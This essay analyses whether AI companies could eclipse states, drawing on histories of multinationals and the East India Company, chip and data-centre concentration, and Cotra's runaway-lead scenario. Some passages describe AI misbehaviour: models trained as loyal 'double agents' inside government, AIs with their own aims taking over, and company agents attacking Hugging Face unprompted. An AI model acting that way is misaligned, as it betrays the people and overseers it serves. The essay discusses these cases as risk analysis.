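The waves are not independent trials either, since Robin Murray in 1971 and Ohmae around 1990 both used IBM as an example. The rule also assumes that the chance of success stays the same, but technology changed between waves. If each generation of technology makes firms a little harder to govern, an estimate based on the early failures will be too low for later predictions.

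The failed predictions are more useful for understanding why multinationals did not escape state control than for estimating how often such predictions fail. Multinationals needed customers, property and legal identity in places that states controlled, which raises the question of whether AI companies need them too. The failures are also strong evidence against any new forecast that repeats the old reasoning. Comparing Nvidia's market value with Japan's GDP is no better than comparing General Motors' sales with Denmark's. The failures are weaker evidence against an argument based on something new, such as an army's dependence on one company's satellites.

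### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also fail because people believed it. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall within a year and the city repairs it, the engineer wasn't wrong just because the bridge is still standing a year later.

Something similar might have happened to the predictions about firms. Suppose that each wave had a 30 per cent chance of ending in an eclipse if governments did nothing, and that the alarm made them do enough to cut it to 3 per cent. The chance of three waves without an eclipse would then be 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there had never been any danger. Three failed predictions are therefore weak evidence about whether the danger was real. If it was, the chance of the fourth prediction coming true stays that low only if governments respond again, and people who cite the earlier failures as a reason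 to relax make that response less likely.

This defence, however, needs evidence that the response followed the warning and was strong enough to matter. Otherwise any failed prediction could count as a successful warning, and no prediction could ever be wrong. The defence fits Ball poorly, because he was recommending a world of stateless corporations rather than warning against it.

The alarm of the 1970s led to action, but the UN's code of conduct never took effect, the OECD's was voluntary, and Congress never passed the Burke–Hartke bill. Expropriations had started to rise before most of the famous warnings, so the alarm did not start the increase.

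Tax is a more plausible case. Governments agreed on a minimum tax in 2021 after years of publicity about profits in tax havens, and profit shifting had already stopped growing once they began to tighten their rules. Economists could at least try to measure the lost revenue, and finance ministers could see from the warning what to fix. The warning probably did change what happened, but it was about tax revenue, so its success is little evidence of whether firms would otherwise have replaced states.

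### Wrong about the state, right about the budget

The calculations so far treat each wave as a failure because no firm replaced a state. The estimates are much higher if a forecaster also counts the lost autonomy and control that Kobrin acknowledged. Corporate tax rates fell as governments competed for investment, and currency traders forced Britain to abandon its exchange rate peg in 1992. If two of the three waves came true in this weaker sense, Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent, of doing the same. If all three did, the probability is 80 per cent.

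Scoring predictions this generously can credit an author for a weaker claim than the one he made. Ohmae announced the end of the nation state, and it would be odd to mark him correct because Ireland collects tax on profits from other countries. Readers of a bold forecast usually pay attention to its boldest claim. It is fairer to score each claim as its author made it. By that standard, Murray did fairly well on company taxes and Howard Perlmutter did badly on super-giant firms.

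If we check only whether firms have replaced states, however, a government could lose control over one thing after another and still pass the test every year, because it would keep its flag and its seat at the United Nations. The rulers of Bengal lost control in a very similar way.

### Companies that ruled territory

For about two and a half centuries, companies governed large parts of the world. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call them company-states. Merchants and investors owned them for profit, but each held a charter from a monarch or legislature that gave it a monopoly on some trade and the right to raise armies, collect taxes, mint coins and punish criminals. European rulers wanted the wealth of distant trade but lacked the money and officials to pursue it themselves. A charter cost a ruler little and left the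 risk with private investors.

The English East India Company gathered its powers gradually, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a study of records from 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders. Its first charter, in 1600, let it make laws as long as they did not conflict with England's. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. Charles II gave it Bombay in 1669, and from 1677 it could mint money.

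The Company also got powers from Indian rulers. *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) describes an embassy that left Patna in 1715 with 160 wagons of presents and supplies for the Mughal emperor. The embassy spent more each month than the Company spent on its garrison in Calcutta, and it obtained a grant of privileges in 1717. The directors in London wanted such grants in the Company's name rather than the English nation's, so that the English government would have no claim to authority in Asia.

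Stern argues that the Company was a kind of government long before its great conquests. Peers (2012), reviewing Stern's book, mentions that Company officials in Madras decided who could carry an umbrella. In 1757 the Company's army defeated the nawab, the ruler of Bengal. Eight years later the Company won the right to collect taxes from about 10 million Bengalis, twice the population of England. Robert Clive, who had commanded the army, wanted to keep a nawab in office as a front, because other Europeans might refuse to recognise the Company as ruler. All the revenue was to go to the Company, so checking only whether Bengal still had a ruler would have missed the Company's power.

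By the 1760s the East India Company's directors had begun to describe its powers as its own rights rather than privileges lent by the Crown. Parliament opened an inquiry in 1767 but settled for £400,000 a year. Within three years the Company could not pay, because of wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers. In a 1772 tract, William Bolts called it "excessively ridiculous" to give traders unlimited sovereign authority. In 1773 the Company had to accept a governor-general approved by Parliament, Warren Hastings, in return for a bailout of about £1.5 million.

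A 1784 law put the Company under the supervision of six commissioners and forbade it to pursue further conquests, but Hastings went on fighting. The House of Commons impeached him, and the House of Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. The Company stopped trading in 1833. In 1858, after a great rebellion, the British government took over India, 101 years after the conquest of Bengal.

This is better evidence that alarm can lead governments to control companies than anything in the 1970s. Edmund Burke, who had defended the Company in 1767, led the case against Hastings and told the Lords that no legitimate government could hand over absolute power. But Parliament had also been worried in 1767 and achieved little, and it gained real control only when the Company needed money.

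The other companies lost their powers in different ways. The Dutch East India Company had conquered so much territory that governing it cost more than trade brought in, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Its lands became a Dutch colonial empire. The Hudson's Bay Company sold its rights over a vast part of Canada in 1870 and carried on as an ordinary business. Phillips and Sharman add that European states had by then learned to govern distant territories themselves, using salaried officials chosen by examination. Rulers chartered new companies in the late nineteenth century to colonise Africa and the Pacific, but most collapsed within a few years or steadily lost money.

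Laplace's rule gives no clearer answer for this class than for the others. Phillips and Sharman concentrate on four companies, all of which held territory for more than a century. Four successes in four trials give the next company a 5/6, or 83 per cent, chance of success. But those four are the famous ones. Adding one failed imitation each from Portugal, Denmark and France, and five of the late nineteenth-century companies, makes four successes in twelve and lowers the estimate to 36 per cent. None of the twelve replaced its own home government, so the rule gives the next company a 1/14, or 7 per cent, chance of doing that.

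The difference between home and host governments matters more than any of these percentages. Britain eventually brought the East India Company under control, but this didn't help the rulers of Bengal, because Britain kept what the Company had taken. A home government's ability to control a company is therefore little reassurance to other countries that depend on it.

The predictions about multinationals are now 59 years old, and the Company's history suggests that it may be too soon to consider them settled. In 1659, 59 years after its charter, the Company had some trading posts and no great conquests. Its victory in Bengal came in its 157th year. But the Company had a legal right to use force almost from the beginning, and no modern multinational has had an army in reserve.

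Some technology entrepreneurs do want territory. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, compare them with the chartered companies and note the same difference. Because the entrepreneurs have no armies, they try to use the state to turn private property into territory. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting a technology company set up its own local government, with its own taxes and courts, if it bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. The plan needed Nevada's consent, as the East India Company had needed the Crown's, and the governor backed down after an outcry.

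## How AI companies differ from the earlier multinationals

The earlier multinationals stayed under state control largely because they needed customers, property and a legal identity in places that states ruled. AI companies need all of these too, along with enormous data centers full of scarce equipment, and technology entrepreneurs who want territory still have to ask a government for it. But AI companies also sell systems that governments increasingly depend on and cannot make themselves.

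### Two home states

By the early 1990s every industrialised country was home to many multinationals, but the companies that build the most capable AI models are nearly all American, with a few Chinese companies some months behind. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

Computing power is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News. China had about 10 per cent of the computing power but 18 per cent of the chips, because many of its chips were weaker, partly as a result of American export controls. Epoch AI could work from customs records because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging.

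This concentration favours the two home governments. A shirt maker could choose among thirty countries, but an AI company that wanted to leave the United States would have to find its chips, electricity and researchers elsewhere, and American export controls would still apply to many of the chips.

Rivalry between countries is the main reason to doubt that governments will restrain AI companies. If only two countries matter in AI, each government may fear that restraining its own companies would help the other. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A government that believes this can slow its companies down but has a strong reason not to. The problem is smaller in China, where, in Segal's view, the Communist Party is plainly in command even when its interests differ from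 the companies'.

Home governments also have security laws that rarely affected companies selling soap or cars. In June 2026, an export order from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models. Under a 1951 law, the American government can forbid inventors to publish or patent their inventions, and several thousand of these secrecy orders are in force. Between 1946 and 1954, no private company in the United States could own a nuclear reactor. Congress could impose the same restriction on the most capable models.

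These laws have limits. Judges can strike down an order, as Rita Lin did when the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic. Export law mainly covers what a company gives to foreigners, so it does much less to restrict what the company's American staff do with a model in their own offices.

### Buildings, electricity and chips

Kobrin expected the internet to free companies from territory, but AI has partly reversed this. In July 2026, more than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Their combined computing power equals that of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common model from 2022, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Most of the sixty largest are in the United States, and three are in China.

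A data centre with 100,000 of those chips uses about 150 megawatts, as much electricity as roughly 120,000 American homes. Its owner cannot hide or move it, and needs the agreement of local planners and the power company. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that adversaries may target these sites to harm their rivals. AI companies have no air defences of their own, so they depend on states to provide them.

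A data centre resembles Vernon's copper mine, since the company has sunk its money in something it cannot move. But an AI company with ten sites can send its customers' requests to another site within seconds, whereas the mine's owner could not move the copper. A data centre also loses value very quickly after a government seizes it. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a government that seized a site with 1 per cent of the world's capacity and could not buy new chips would have 0.3 per cent after a year and less than 0.1 per cent after two. Seizure is therefore a weak threat unless the government can also get new chips. Cutting off the electricity is a much stronger threat, and any government with a data centre on its territory can make it.

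Chips give some states an even stronger hold over AI companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes about nine in ten of the world's advanced chips, according to The Contrarian's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?*. TSMC relies on printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands and on Japanese chemicals. When Reagan tried to stop the Siberian pipeline in 1982, European factories could build the compressors it needed. Nobody outside the Netherlands sells a substitute for ASML's best machines, so an export ban on them works much better than Reagan's did.

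Some chips get through anyway. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as probable smuggling. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), and at $30,000 each the missing $3.2 billion would buy at most about 107,000. Liang's figures imply a world total equal to about 44 million H100s, so China's share of about a tenth would be 4.4 million, and the smuggled chips would add only 2 or 3 per cent to that. The true addition could be higher, because this is only one route and some of the chips may be better than H100s.

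A stronger objection is that Washington controls little of the supply chain by itself and needs the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments to cooperate. It has also so far used chip controls against other countries, not to discipline an American AI company. Companies also adapt to the rules, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its best chips several times so that it could legally sell them in China. And because demand for AI chips exceeds supply, Nvidia, rather than any government, often decides who has to wait.

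### A product that is out of date in months

In the obsolescing bargain, a government gains bargaining power over a firm once the firm has sunk its money and local people can run the business. These conditions help the government little if the product keeps changing, which is why Kobrin found that high-technology manufacturers kept their bargaining power. AI is an extreme case of such a product. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor in November, so a government that seized a copy of Fable 5 would have had an old model within five months.

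Eden and colleagues list other ways a firm can keep the terms it negotiated, such as spreading its sites across several countries, forming alliances with local firms, and bringing the government into the business. Technology companies do all of these. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser.

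Constantly developing new products protects a company much less against its home government than against a host government. The laboratory that designed a radio factory's next radio was abroad, where the host government could not reach it, but the laboratories of OpenAI and Anthropic are in California. If the US government compelled one of them to work for it, it would get the next AI model as well as the current one, provided the researchers stayed and worked as hard as before, which it could not easily force them to do.

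The need for renewal also makes AI companies dependent on suppliers and investors. An oil company with a producing field could wait out a dispute with a government for years. If an AI company started with the same computing power as its rivals and got no new chips for a year while they grew at the average rate, it would end the year with less than a third of their computing power. It also has to keep raising money, and Anthropic has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. The need for renewal therefore strengthens an AI company against governments that only want its product, but weakens it against anyone who controls its chips, electricity or funding.

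### Governments that depend on the companies

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compares governments' need for AI to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI can find flaws in important software, its defenders need AI to find them first. A government cannot opt out, because its enemies' use of AI creates the need.

Governments already depend on AI companies for defence. According to Segal, the American military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran while the Pentagon was declaring Anthropic a security risk. The companies also hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country.

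Governments have long depended on arms makers without losing control over them. Lockheed Martin builds America's main fighter aircraft, and no other company could take over the job quickly. But Lockheed also depends on the American government, which provides most of its revenue and decides where it may sell abroad. AI companies, by contrast, sell to millions of customers. Unlike Lockheed, Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon, because the whole contract was worth only a few days of its revenue.

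The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic because it had other suppliers. A government's dependence on an industry gives no single company much power as long as the companies compete. To force a government to give in, all of the leading companies would have to withhold their models together, and in February OpenAI instead agreed within hours to supply its models. The evidence so far shows that governments need AI companies, but not that they need any particular one.

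### Machines in place of staff

Armies and companies both consist of people who can refuse to cooperate. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing intelligence, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave.

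Models that can do the work of researchers, analysts and drone pilots would make such refusals matter less, which could help a company that wanted to use force. The East India Company had about 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century, and a modern company would struggle to recruit a fraction of that number in secret. It would need far fewer people if software flew its drones. Cotra imagines drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere, so that people might need police drones to protect them.

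The same change would help governments at least as much. They have bigger budgets, already own the weapons, and could legally replace soldiers and officials who might object to an order. A company's drones would also have to come from factories that inspectors could visit. This is mostly speculation for now, since no army can do without people. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written discussion, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that all the leading laboratories were using AI tools to speed up their own developers, but that the process was not very neat.

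If models do replace staff, power will go to whoever instructs the models, which could be a chief executive or a president. It is also possible that nobody will control them. In July, agents working for a company attacked Hugging Face, though the company had not told them to.

### Models the public never sees

A car company has little reason to hold back its best car, but AI companies regularly have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to organisations it chose. While such a gap lasts, the company knows something about what AI can do that most governments do not.

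Governments were also badly informed about the earlier multinationals. They lacked figures on money and jobs, which made it hard to tax or plan. With AI companies, a government that doesn't know what a model can do could be unprepared for an attack.

Commercial pressure limits how long a company can hold a model back, because the company needs revenue to cover its enormous expenses. But suppose a set of chips would earn $10 million a day from customers, while using them for the company's own research would speed up the next model by an amount worth $15 million a day. The company would then make more by keeping its best model to itself. This will happen more often as models get better at research.

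A home government can reduce the gap by testing models before release, and it can at least see how many chips and how much power a company uses. In September the companies promised to let auditors check their internal controls, though the promise is voluntary. This difference favours the companies even against their home governments, and Cotra's argument relies on it.

### Countries that only buy AI

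Most countries are home to none of the leading companies, and for them nearly every difference looks worse.

| Difference | The companies' home state | A country that only buys AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two home states | Has the companies within reach | Has to choose between American and Chinese suppliers |
| Immovable data centres | Can halt most of a company's work | Can halt only the sites on its own soil |
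| Few chip suppliers | The United States can restrict sales with its allies' help | Has no leverage, unless it is one of the suppliers |
| Security law | Reaches the laboratory | Reaches the local office |
| Constant renewal | Can reach the next model too | Never gets to the point where it can run the business alone |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Can switch between rival companies | Can lose access if either a company or its home government decides so |
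| Unreleased models | Can demand tests | Usually has to take the company's word |

The home government's authority over an AI company does little to reassure foreign customers. When Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, users in Canada and Europe lost access because the American government had authority over the company. The Contrarian notes that the Emirati company G42 had to remove Huawei's equipment from its operations when Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Washington won this concession even though the Emirates were paying for much of the project and had the electricity.

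Rich host countries had trouble with foreign companies backed by a home government even when the asset was in the ground. Eden and colleagues describe a study of Canada's National Energy Program, which tried to increase Canadian ownership of the country's oil in the early 1980s. The foreign oil companies moved drilling rigs out of Canada, cancelled investments and got the American government to support them, and the programme failed. Oil prices also fell at the time, which probably hurt the programme as much as the companies did.

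Buyers do have some options. A country that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer decides, though it will soon need a newer one. Countries can also build their own models, as France and India are trying to do. The Contrarian estimates the market for such "sovereign AI" at $80 billion in 2026, about a tenth of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing power over several years.

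Segal reports that middle-sized powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. This approach worked for countries that imported their electrical equipment, but they could keep running their generators if the country that made them imposed sanctions. Customers who use an AI model over the internet would lose access immediately.

### A lead of a few months

In June 2026, Cotra made the most direct modern case that a firm could eclipse a state, and her argument doesn't depend on revenue or market value. She says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are currently within a few months of one another in ability, and ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, which is why the Pentagon could change suppliers. But if AI systems greatly speed up AI research, she argues, a lead of a few months could become a huge one.

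Suppose one company automates its research three months before its nearest rival, and automation makes research go twenty times as fast. In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it would have in five years at the old speed. When the rival automates too, it is three months behind on the calendar, but its models are five years behind at the old speed, which is longer than ChatGPT has been public.

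At that point, Cotra argues, other companies' models might not be good enough to defend anyone against the leading company's. "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude," she writes. The company could then gain power by selling the army and the police models trained to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, which would fill the government with double agents. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

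One answer would be to always keep several companies equally advanced. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and might be dangerous, because companies in a close race have less time to make their models safe. She would rather require companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to do something else. An independent body would check compliance with both rules.

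The rule on selling models would close the gap between what a company has and what everyone else knows about, but it would also have let anyone buy Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because it was good at attacking software. Price matters too, since a company could run a million copies of a model while its customers could afford a thousand. The rule also conflicts with security law as Washington applied it in June, when the Commerce Department ordered a company to stop selling to foreigners.

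Training models to obey the law is a better answer to the double agents, but somebody has to decide what the law is. Two American courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic. In such disputes, a model serving the Pentagon would have had to rely on its own interpretation of the law or wait for a ruling, and soldiers do not always have time to wait. It would also be unclear whose law an American model in a Brazilian ministry should obey.

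Cotra's argument also requires that the leader's discoveries stay secret. In the discussion with Clark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that no lead in AI had lasted so far. Google was far ahead in 2017 and OpenAI a few years later, but rivals caught up each time, perhaps by hiring each other's staff, listening to rumours or copying products. Patel was unsure whether AI that improves itself would change this. If research went twenty times as fast, a rumour that took two months to spread would arrive after the leader had made more than three years of progress at today's pace. But however fast research went, a thief could still copy a finished model. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that laboratories should stop improving their methods until they can protect their models, because otherwise China could steal the most powerful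 one. Such a theft would move the lead from a company to a state.

### How fast, and for whom

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, even if AI found thousands of promising drugs next year, companies would need years of clinical trials before they could sell them, unless regulators changed how trials work. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they compared AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to rebuild the factories first.

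They also doubt that AI research will soon see runaway acceleration. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. One set of papers is a small sample in a fast-moving field, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

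If they are right, Cotra's leader would find its advantage hard to use, because new weapons need factories, tests and supplies, and a government would have time to notice. Their argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. An attack also either works or doesn't, and AI improves fastest at tasks with such clear results. Slow institutions also protect governments less than they protect hospitals. Thousands of organisations have to change before AI can transform medicine, but a company that uses AI against a state has to change only itself, and it may be the organisation best prepared to do so.

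Forecasters disagree widely about the speed of research. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. He meant that better AI would keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months, which is the factor of twenty in the example above. His median date for full automation of work was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of the singularity above 50 per cent. Christiano gave a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than any human expert, by 2030.

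The answer to Erdil's question about chips also affects how much power governments have over AI companies. If research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips, a company that already has enough could keep improving its models after a government stopped new deliveries. If progress needs ever more chips, governments that control the supply keep their power over the company throughout.

A runaway in research would also not be enough for a company to eclipse a state. Suppose the chance of a runaway is 15 per cent, the middle of Erdil's range. Suppose one company then has a one-in-three chance of getting far ahead and an even chance of keeping control of its own AI, and there is a one-in-three chance that its government fails to step in. Multiplying these gives about 0.8 per cent, or about 3 per cent if the chance of a runaway is 50 per cent. The last three probabilities multiplied are only illustrative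 guesses, and people who agree about the speed of research could still disagree about them by a factor of ten.

Kokotajlo would dispute the guess about control. He mainly fears that the companies will lose control and that AIs with aims of their own will end up in charge. In that case, both the state and the company would have lost their authority.

### Nationalisation and merger

Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and give the executive branch control over which models they release and what aims they train into them. This worried Linch too, because it would also concentrate power.

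Recent politics supports the first half of that forecast. On 5 June, the day Cotra's essay appeared, President Trump told reporters that the government might take part ownership of AI companies, which he said "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had also supported the idea. A month later, Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to American public funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

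Such a stake would be valuable but might give the government little control. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $88 billion after its first day of trading, but it would have carried only 5 per cent of the votes. The Chinese government's 1 per cent stakes in technology companies give it more influence because they come with special rights. An ordinary stake could even lead a government to regulate the company less strictly, since rules that hurt the company would also cost the treasury money.

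Full nationalisation would be much harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority, so a president would probably need Congress. The Constitution also requires fair payment to the owners, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion, a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The government could avoid both problems by leaving the owners in place and taking over the companies' decisions through export licences, security clearances and contracts.

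Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not own a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer replies in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every revolution in information technology brings calls for political control or state ownership. This is another argument from a reference class, and the class is less reassuring than he suggests, because calls for state ownership of communications have often succeeded. The American government took over the telephone companies in 1918 and gave them back a year later, and most European governments owned their telephone networks until the 1980s or later.

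A merger of company and state power would be a different outcome from either side winning. Suppose a president and the head of the leading AI company each need the other. The president protects the company from competitors, lawsuits and state regulators. In return, the company gives the government its best models first, trains them to follow the president's orders, and denies them to the president's opponents. The company is still subject to the law, which officials have written to suit it, and the government still has control of the company, but people outside the arrangement have lost control of both.

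Earlier writers mostly missed this possibility because they were asking whether firms or states were gaining power. Vernon worried about home governments working through companies, and Barnet and Müller about companies working through governments, but all three treated companies and governments as separate, with different interests. The East India Company is a closer precedent in some ways, because in the 1760s Parliament settled for a yearly payment and let it go on ruling Bengal.

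Several things that restrain a government would also restrain a merger. Judges can rule against both partners, rival companies can expose the favours, and officials and engineers can refuse to take part. The first two were working in 2026, since Anthropic won in one court and the leading companies were competing hard. Capable models would weaken the third, because a government that could replace officials and soldiers with AI would need fewer people to cooperate. Cotra's rule that models should obey the law was meant to restrain a chief executive, but it would be at least as useful against a president, provided the president could not change how the models were trained.
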